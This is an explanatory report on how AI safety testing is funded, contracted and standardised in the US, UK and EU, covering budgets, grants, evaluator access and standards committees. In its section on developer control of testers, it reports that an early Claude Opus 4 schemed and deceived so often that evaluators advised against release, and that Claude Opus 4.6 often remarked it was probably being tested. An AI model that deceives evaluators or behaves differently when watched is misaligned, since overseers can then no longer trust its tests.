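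The yearly appropriation is further behind. In April, members of the House asked the leaders of the Appropriations Committee for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work, in a letter available from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) as *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 gives NIST $1.1 billion in total, and the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no separate figure for the centre. Congress had passed none of its regular funding bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government has run since then on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws mostly continue last year's spending, so the centre's default funding is still about $10 million.

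### The White House takes a closer hold

An agency also depends on whoever appoints its director and decides what it may publish. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of the centre. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to ABC News.

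The centre's work also became harder to observe during this period. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. This affects the next budget as well as the present one, because published findings are among the best arguments a testing agency has for more money. Britain's institute, UK AISI, has received more public credit. In documents describing their recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed weaknesses that UK AISI had found, but Transformer found none credited to the American centre. The companies choose what to put in those documents, so the American testers may have found problems that the companies didn't mention.

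Good test results might not have given CAISI much say. When the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the centre's staff had apparently tested the model involved only days before. According to Transformer, their findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a power struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

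In October the White House was planning to move three senior officials from the centre into the White House, according to a report by The Information that the Singaporean broadcaster CNA relayed. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

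Both stories rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the exact arrangement remains uncertain. It is also unclear whether the arrangement is legal. The 2026 funding deal barred agencies from redirecting money to relocate offices or staff without Congress's approval, but informally changing whom people report to may not involve redirecting money.

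Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others reply that a small unit inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and that working closely with the president's staff could make it more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

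The reply has some merit. Distance didn't protect the centre's reports, which stopped appearing months before the planned move. UK AISI is also close to its head of government, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and it has more influence across government than CAISSI. But UK AISI still publishes its findings. An adviser who can privately tell the president that a model is dangerous may do a lot of good, but if the president disagrees, Congress and the public will have no way of knowing that she was right.

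### Who can propose more money in Britain

In Britain, only ministers can propose public spending. Members of Parliament can vote to reduce or refuse a sum but can't increase it, and the House of Commons last refused one in 1919. An MP in Obernolte's position could make speeches about UK AISI's budget but couldn't offer an amendment to raise it. The institute's ministry and the Treasury agree on the amount.

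This has worked in the institute's favour so far. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and later reported a budget of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government proposed an extra £120 million without first needing rival committees to agree. The same arrangement would make the money easy to take away, because no law requires UK AISI to exist and a new government that lost interest would only need to propose a smaller sum.

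Outside researchers deal with UK AISI mainly through its grants. The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which pays for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend and keeping them under human control. The institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. It invites applicants from fields as far apart as cryptography, economics and cognitive science, and its published research agenda for the scheme explains which unsolved problems in each field might matter for AI. The institute's staff and outside experts review the bids with help from an advisory board of scientists. The board's members have included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

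Other organisations pay for part of the scheme. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences were among its partners from the start, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI promised £5.6 million in February 2026, helping to bring the total to £27 million. By then the institute had chosen the first 60 projects. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the selection, only allow more of the approved projects to go ahead.

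The order of events supports that claim for the first round, because the agenda was already in print when OpenAI joined. It is less reassuring about later rounds, because a scheme that gets a fifth of its money from one developer has a reason to avoid topics that would annoy that developer, even if nobody mentions it. The partners who joined at the beginning also had more opportunity to comment on the agenda than OpenAI did. But the agenda is broad enough to recruit cryptographers, which makes it hard to believe that any one company designed it to suit itself.

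### A programme director, a panel or a work programme

Britain also funds AI safety research through ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports projects that are likely to fail but would matter a great deal if they succeeded. ARIA hires programme directors and lets each choose a goal and how to pursue it. One director, the mathematician and computer scientist David Dalrymple, designed a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. His idea was that people could trust an advanced AI system with, say, an electricity grid if a separate system first proved mathematically that its actions would stay within safe limits.

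Many experts doubt that anyone can describe the real world precisely enough for such a proof. A committee of them might never have funded the programme, which is the main argument for letting one person choose. The disadvantage is that a researcher who thinks the approach is wrong has to look for money elsewhere. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a director turned down.

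The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leaves more of the choice to researchers. Its staff describe an area, often a broad one, and scientists propose their own questions within it. Panels of other scientists judge each proposal on its intellectual merit and likely benefit to society, and NSF staff make the final recommendation. In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Peer review protects researchers from the whims of a single official, but it tends to favour questions and methods that established scientists respect.

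Politicians have much more influence over NSF's total budget than over its research topics. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) notes that the House committee's report for 2027 "encourages" the foundation to support research on AI's effects on society. This encouragement isn't binding. The Trump administration asked for the foundation's 2026 budget to be cut by about 57 per cent. Congress, which can change the president's proposal, gave the foundation $8.8 billion, only slightly less than the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

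For 2027 the administration requested a 54 per cent cut to the National Science Foundation's budget. The House committee's bill would give the agency $7 billion, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), while the Senate's draft would again give it $8.8 billion. The $1.8 billion difference is many times what the United States spends on testing AI models, and it will affect how many safety researchers get a grant even if neither chamber mentions AI safety.

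In the European Union, most of the argument over what to fund happens before anyone applies. For Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, the European Commission drafts a work programme that lists topics and the money for each, usually for two years at a time. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft, and outside experts later score the applications. The Commission also takes advice from partnerships with industry, including one on AI, data and robotics whose members include companies and research institutes. A company that wants a certain topic therefore has to make its case a year or more before the competition opens. University researchers who first learn of a topic from the published call can usually only decide whether their work fits it.

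### How the sums compare

| Programme | Amount | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, appropriation | $10m a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Stopgap law until 11 December |
| CAISSI, Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10m in total | Two years | In use |
| CAISSI under H.R. 9363 | $20m a year | 2027 to 2032 | Through committee in June 2026 |
| CAISSI under the June 2026 draft bill | $100m a year | 2027 to 2029 | Never introduced as a single bill |
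| UK AISI, budget | £66m a year | Figure from before the 2026 increase | In use |
| UK AISI, extra money | £120m | Announced October 2026 | Government proposal |
| Alignment Project | £27m in total | By February 2026 | First grants awarded |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m in total | Several years from 2024 | Programme budget |
| NSF, safety of learning systems | $20m in total | 2023 and 2024 | Awards made |

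Some of these amounts are yearly and others cover a whole programme, so they can't simply be added up. An authorisation also permits spending but doesn't require it, so even if H.R. 9363 became law, the appropriators could still give the centre $10 million.

Published comparisons of British and American funding differ mainly because they use different American figures. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that of the American centre, while ABC News puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer includes half of the loan in its American figure of $15 million, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million. ABC News uses only the $10 million appropriation, which implies about $80 million. Both ratios therefore describe much the same British budget of £66 million, or $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, and rounding can account for most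 of the remaining difference. Neither comparison includes the £120 million that the British government has proposed.

UK AISI has a little over three times as many staff as CAISSI, a smaller gap than in funding, so it has nearly twice as much money per person. It gives some of that money to outside researchers as grants, which lets it influence what universities study as well as what its own staff test.

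### Private money and the charge of steering

Philanthropic funders set agendas by paying for work before a government thinks to ask for it. Coefficient Giving is probably the largest of them in AI safety. Its grants have supported researchers and policy institutes for about a decade, and officials who need an expert will often find one whose career it helped to start. It also pays for some of the public discussion. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder in the same article that finds CAISSI short of money and influence. Readers can take that funding into account, though the facts in the article may be just as sound as they would be with another funder.

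Critics see a network steering policy. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in that report thought this drew attention to distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and towards rules that large companies could comply with more easily than small ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic does have ties to Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of the philanthropy's founders now works there.

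Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had supported a Californian safety law that exempted developers with revenue below $500 million a year. That exemption is evidence against the claim that Anthropic was trying to crush start-ups. Defenders of the philanthropies add that somebody had to pay for this research when governments would not, and that elected officials remain free to ignore the results.

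American officials have ignored requests for money. Support for a larger testing centre extends well beyond one philanthropic network and includes OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, and the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute's magazine, City Journal, made the case in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026). Yet the centre's appropriation is the same as in 2024. The White House also removed a director who had worked at Anthropic, and his connection with the company seems to have counted against him. If Anthropic and its allies controlled the centre's agenda, they would presumably have prevented his removal.

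The criticism has more force when it concerns what researchers study. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies with human participants, which can show, for example, whether people come to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Most agreed that such studies were valuable, but they named time, money and access to participants as the main obstacles. Researchers with a technical background valued the studies less than the other respondents did. The paper also cites earlier critics of AI safety's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which Coefficient Giving grew. These critics argued that the links had made researchers in the field too alike in outlook and shut out other people.

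The survey can't establish that philanthropists caused the shortage. It recruited mainly through one conference, and experiments with people would be slow and expensive whoever paid for them. But a funder's preferences can still influence public spending after its grants end. For example, a philanthropy might support mostly technical work for ten years, and a ministry might then ask the leading specialists to draft a call for proposals and sit on the panel. The ministry may well end up with a technical programme, even if nobody from the philanthropy ever contacts it.

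## Who writes and wins the contracts to test AI models?

A contract to test an AI model leaves the winner much less freedom to choose questions than a research grant usually does, because it normally specifies which model to examine, what to look for and who may read the results. The three common arrangements differ in who pays, who sets the scope and who picks the tester.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who picks the tester |
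|---|---|---|---|
| A government buys tests | Taxpayers | The agency, often after asking suppliers for advice | The agency |
| A developer hires a tester | The developer | The developer and the tester, by negotiation | The developer |
| A tester works unpaid or on philanthropic money | The tester or its donors | The tester, within the access it gets | The tester volunteers, and the developer accepts or refuses |

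UK AISI and its American counterpart spend public money, but, much like a charity, they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The AI Office, however, can demand access by law, which makes its contracts unusually important.

### Six contracts for the AI Office

In July 2025 the European Commission invited bids from outside specialists to help its AI Office enforce the AI Act. It had already decided which risks they would study. The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots, each a separate contract. Four cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI systems; and harmful manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the Act, names the same four risks. The fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", a broad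 term for harms that depend on how people and institutions use a system. The sixth is for software and cloud computing to test AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

The sums were modest. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total as €9.08 million before the competition opened, while licitatia.ro's Romanian listing of the tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives €9.33 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). If the Commission had divided the smaller figure equally, each lot would have received about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year for three years.

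Bidders had less than seven weeks over the summer, from 10 July to 25 August, to apply. Forming a consortium in that time is much easier for organisations that already know each other. Readers who noticed the newsletter's advance warning had a little longer.

EU procurement law allows the Commission to choose a bid on price alone, on cost, or on the best combination of quality and price. The Commission can also reject a bidder whose other interests might damage the work. American organisations could take part, since FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit, leads the group that won the CBRN lot.

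For each of the five lots on particular risks, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. A risk model describes, step by step, how harm could come about. For a biological weapon, it might cover the stages at which an amateur would normally fail and whether an AI model would get them past those stages. A threshold is the point at which the AI model gives too much help.

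The contractor then develops tests that only the Commission may see, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. It also fits existing public tests into the same framework and writes a standard procedure and report template. The Commission can request more demanding work, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The contractor regularly briefs the AI Office on new models and incidents. The amount of each kind of work varies between lots.

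A contractor probably has most influence in the workshops on thresholds. Suppose 10 per cent of amateurs complete a dangerous laboratory task without help and 18 per cent complete it with a model's help. The model is acceptable if the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, but not if it is an increase of half. AI Office staff attend the workshops and can reject a contractor's draft, but they hired the contractor partly because they lacked the expertise to write one.

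The winners come from a small group of organisations. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the nonprofit's two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, had already won a contract from CAISI to develop similar tests (SecureBio, 2026). SaferAI has reviewed UK AISI's methods of assessing risk. The EU, US and UK therefore rely on overlapping groups of specialists. This gives them experienced people and results that are easier to compare, but all three may miss a danger that those specialists have overlooked.

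Some contractors also have ties to the companies that the AI Office supervises. For example, SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release. A firm that wants more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient when it tests that developer's model for a regulator. A rule could stop a contractor from testing the same model for both the regulator and the company. A broader rule against hiring anyone who has ever worked with a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests.

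The sociotechnical lot went to a group led by Technopolis, a research consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The work began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. Technopolis knows what the Code's drafters meant, which should save time, but an outsider might be quicker to notice anything the Code left out.

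### How Britain buys its tests

UK AISI buys tests through its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The largest recent contract whose details appear in an award notice was for research and tests on models' cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the ministry received 18 bids, 13 from small or medium-sized firms, and chose Rethink Priorities UK. The contract is worth up to £5 million, twice the initial estimate.

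DSIT gave quality 70 per cent of the marks, price 20 per cent and social value 10 per cent. Suppose one bidder scores 90 out of 100 for quality and another scores 80, with equal marks for social value. The better bidder could charge 50 per cent more and still win by a fraction of a mark under a common formula, which gives the cheapest bid full marks for price and the others proportionally fewer. Whoever defines and judges quality therefore has much more influence than anyone negotiating the price. This weighting seems right for AI testing, since a cheap test that misses a dangerous capability could be worse than no test.

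The competition was open only to suppliers on a government list for AI services. Such lists, called dynamic purchasing systems, are fairly easy to join, and they let a ministry run a competition without advertising each contract to the whole market. A specialist who has never considered selling to the government may not hear of a contract until somebody has won it.

Rethink Priorities grew out of effective altruism and has received grants from Coefficient Giving. It beat 17 other bidders, so it is hard to attribute the award to its connections alone. Critics of philanthropic influence might still see the award as support for their case. Their stronger argument would be that years of grants helped it build the expertise the ministry was looking for.

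Other purchases involved no competition. In 2024 the ministry hired Turing Innovations for red-teaming with human experts, on the grounds that nobody else could do it for technical reasons. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* gives the price as £160,750.23. The ministry published that notice only because a change to the contract had pushed its value above the threshold for publishing one. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), published in January, announced a new centre to create tests for AI systems. It is a type of notice that British public bodies issue before they award a contract directly.

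SaferAI's review of UK AISI's methods also came from a direct award. The award notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), lists a cost of £63,542.92, and its only explanation is "absence of competition for technical reason". UK AISI's own ministry chose and paid the people who would judge the institute's work, which is the same conflict of interest as when a developer hires its own evaluator. Still, a full competition for such a small sum might have been wasteful.

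The ministry has sometimes delegated the search for testers. In October 2024 it paid the company Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, because UK AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number it could run. The ministry published the award notice in October 2025, seven months after the contract had ended, when it was too late for anyone who disliked the arrangement to ask for changes (DSIT, 2025).

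Suppliers can also influence what the government buys. In January 2025 DSIT was considering a three-year, £19.5 million agreement with several suppliers. Its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) invited interested firms to an online meeting, where their suggestions would help "shape a future procurement strategy". DSIT had already listed nine kinds of work, including tests of persuasion, cyber misuse and AI's wider effects on society.

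An official who consulted no one might specify a test that no one could perform. But a firm that makes one kind of test, like Northgate in the invented example, has a reason to recommend it. An open meeting is therefore safer than a private conversation with one company. Any supplier could ask to attend the ministry's meeting, each could send only two people, and the ministry promised to publish its slides.

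### American agreements and the government as a customer

CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after a model's release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so testing only the protected version may show that the model refuses to help with a cyber attack, but not what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.

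The developer decides whether to provide such a version. The centre can ask for it, and a company that wants good relations with Washington will often agree. If the company refuses, the only consequence would normally be a less informative test.

The government has more leverage as a customer. In 2026 CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, test AI tools before agencies use them. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI will help the GSA choose tests and interpret results, and the two will write checklists for other agencies. The work supports USAi, a platform where officials can try different models.

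Separately, the GSA drafted a contract clause that would give the government a right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. Tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. A developer that refused could lose the sale, so the GSA would not need a new law or the developer's voluntary cooperation. The government could also set the scope of the tests itself, whereas CAISI had to negotiate with each developer.

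The GSA could use that freedom to run thorough safety tests or political ones. President Trump has ordered agencies to avoid AI that he considers "woke", and FedScoop could not establish whether the GSA's tests would check for such bias. The GSA did not answer questions about its methods or whether it would publish the results. The draft also requires contractors to let the government use their products for "any lawful Government purpose". An earlier dispute over a similar demand led to a government-wide ban on Anthropic. The clause combines the tests with this demand, so a company can't accept one and refuse the other unless it persuades the GSA to change the draft.

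On 27 July 2026, NIST announced a separate platform for comparing models. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data the developers have never seen (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The models therefore can't have memorised the answers in training, which is a common problem with published tests.

The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None appears to measure whether a model could help an attacker or escape human control. In the first phase, NIST will accept only a few more tests and models from outside, but it plans to expand gradually. Organisations with suitable data can propose tests, so those that can afford to assemble a large private data set will have an advantage in deciding what NIST measures next.

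### What a developer controls when it lets testers in

Developers usually control which version of a model an evaluator tests, how much time and access the evaluator gets, which questions it examines and what it can publish, whether or not they pay for the evaluation.

Testers may examine a version of a model that the public never gets. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the developer's description of a new model and its tests. It released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but readers had to rely mainly on the company's own tests for evidence that the fix had worked.

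Testers sometimes have too little time to establish much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo received a version on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. The model often wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo concluded that a proper assessment would need many more experiments and declined to give one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, warned in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort might have revealed greater abilities.

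The depth of an evaluator's access determines which questions it can answer, but better access can come with tighter control over publication. An evaluator who can only send a model messages and read its replies may miss deception that would be obvious from the model's written reasoning. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI showed METR some of that reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR had to let OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report. METR disclosed this condition and noted that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

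Developers also choose most of the test questions, because most tests take place inside the company. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Those who worked in industry evaluated their own products with red-teaming, user feedback and usage records, not published benchmarks. One suspected that companies publish benchmarks partly for public relations. Five people are too few to represent the industry, and they worked on subjects such as mental health and bias, not weapons or cyber attacks. But earlier research cited in the paper also found that companies rarely share their internal tests or let outsiders examine them.

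METR doesn't accept money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Paying regardless of the result removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an assessor who wants another contract may still avoid upsetting the client. An unpaid evaluator that depends on the developer for early access to its next model has a similar incentive.

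A contract can even stop a tester from disclosing who paid. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's record score on the benchmark in December 2024. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but a safety test with the same terms would be hard to trust even if the tester did everything properly.

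### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have good reasons to want to choose their testers. An unreleased model is valuable, and a tester may learn how to defeat its safeguards or how to use it to plan an attack. A careless tester could leak that knowledge to criminals or competitors.

Governments have the same worry about their own contractors. Suppliers under the agreement DSIT was considering in 2025 would have handled material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and the ministry required them to have basic cyber security certification. A public body could check testers in a similar way and publish a list of those it considered secure. Developers could then reasonably refuse testers who weren't on the list, but security would be a much weaker reason for picking their favourite from those who were.

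Expertise is perhaps a better argument. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a developer that has worked with most of them knows which ones find real problems. An official might choose a large consultancy that writes excellent reports but knows little about AI. However, the developer also knows which evaluator finds the fewest problems. Companies that sincerely want to find flaws will use that knowledge well, but a rule also has to work for companies that don't.

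Speed also favours developers. The AI Office opened its competition in July 2025, and its contractors started work in January 2026. Frontier developers may release several models in six months. If they had to wait for a new tender each time, they would probably delay their releases or lobby to abolish the tests.

A government doesn't need a new tender for every model. The AI Office can now request tests from contractors it has already chosen, and UK AISI's staff can begin as soon as they have access. The need for speed is a reason to choose testers in advance, but it does little to settle who should choose them.

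### Who picks the auditor under the rules of 2026?

The most prominent American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leaves AI companies to choose who tests their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page document commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board.

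The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies that signed it will choose their own auditors. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards that their auditors may apply. A company could hire a demanding auditor, and a board that feared lawsuits might insist on one. But if a company hired a lenient auditor, the accord would give the government no legal means to replace that auditor.

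Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can already take legal action against companies that deceive consumers. The force could press companies to choose better auditors, but a company that resisted would be breaking only a voluntary promise.

Some developers have offered outsiders more access than the accord requires. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model throughout its development rather than rush through a few days of tests before release. They might also see internal results that never appear in a system card. But unless someone else chooses the evaluators, the company decides whom to invite and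 whether to invite them back.

Californian legislators have considered having the state approve auditors rather than assign one to each company. Under the 2025 version of a bill called SB 813, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection against lawsuits. Developers would choose whether to seek a certificate and which approved organisation to ask. If several organisations competed for their business, the strictest might get no customers. The attorney general could guard against this by withdrawing approval from lax organisations, but would first have to identify them.

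AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let members of the public report misconduct. This might keep out obvious frauds and make it easier to trace a bad auditor's other clients, but the audited company could still choose any auditor on the register. Proposals to have a third party assign auditors centrally would remove that choice.

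In Europe, the AI Office chooses its own contractors, but developers may also hire outside evaluators to show that they are following the Code of Practice. The office is still working out how independent and how well qualified those evaluators must be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gave experts nine days in June to apply for an online workshop on the question, planned for July. The office would select people for their experience in evaluating advanced models, their published work on AI governance, or both.

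Many people who fit that description work for organisations that developers might hire. They know which requirements are practical, and would probably object to a rule that let a developer rewrite their findings. They have less reason to propose rules that would disqualify their own organisations, such as a ban on evaluators who have recently earned money from the same developer. The AI Office doesn't have to take their advice, but if none of them suggests such a ban, its staff will have to think of it themselves.

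## Who writes the technical standards for AI safety?

The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its AI systems. The European Commission requested it in May 2023, and it took legal effect in October 2026 as EN 18286. It applies to systems classed as high-risk under the Act, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to run a power grid. The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate Code of Practice, which different people wrote using a different method.

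### From a request to legal effect

The Commission sent its request to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out a third body, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Bias baked in*, 2025). By choosing the standards bodies, the Commission was therefore also deciding who would have influence.

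If no government asks for a standard, a member can propose one by submitting a title and a scope. For example, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, from the British standards body BSI, proposes a guide to how the AI Act standards fit together. BSI invited the public to comment on the proposal. The scope is easiest to change at this stage. Once members have agreed on it, anyone who wants to add a new subject usually has to persuade them to reopen it or start a separate project.

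Experts then draft the text. CEN and CENELEC gave the AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which has five working groups. A convenor runs each group's meetings and judges when its members have reached consensus, and an editor is responsible for each text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can offer it as the starting text, and everyone else then has to propose changes to it. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people really follow the work and at most five do the writing.

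A finished draft goes to a public consultation called the Enquiry, where anyone interested can comment through a national standards body. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner organisations, including the European trade union federation, that can also comment. The national bodies then normally vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. Each body first settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. A company with offices in five countries can therefore argue for the same change in five mirror committees before the European committee meets.

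The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. Publication alone had no legal effect. The European Commission first checks a published standard against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal only if it reflects the law accurately (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October, Digital Policy Alert reports. A company that follows the standard is now presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which deals with quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), but it still has to show separately that it meets the other articles.

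The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite its technical content. Its position is much like that of the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who can only accept or reject what the agenda-setter proposes, and refusing becomes harder as the date when companies need the standard approaches. To avoid late surprises, seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The review gave the drafters an early indication of what the Commission would reject.

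### Who employs the members of JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. The Commission says it has no official figures on the members' employers, because the list on the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to fill the gap by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles. It added people whom other members had described as taking part, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. This produced 143 names:

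| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group found that corporations and consultancies together supplied 55 per cent of the people it identified. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

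The count is incomplete. The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 experts, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* puts attendance at a May 2025 meeting at over 300. The group could not confirm every person's membership. It saw no reason to expect some kinds of member to be overrepresented in its sample, but consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

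In March 2025 the standards committee's inclusiveness group, led by a trade union representative, surveyed the committee's members. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a password-protected platform, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or who counted as independent.

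Both counts could describe the same committee. If the consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, company employees would make up only 38 per cent of the sample. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays for the work, and consultants don't have to declare their clients. In January 2025, two months before the questionnaire, the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry representatives were still in the majority.

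Companies also have many seats on the national committees that decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society had two of the 89 seats on the British committee and 4 per cent of those on the French one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but a respected delegate can still influence a discussion by asking the right question. One expert described an apparent consensus in which people from seven countries who supported the same point turned out to "all have the same line manager".

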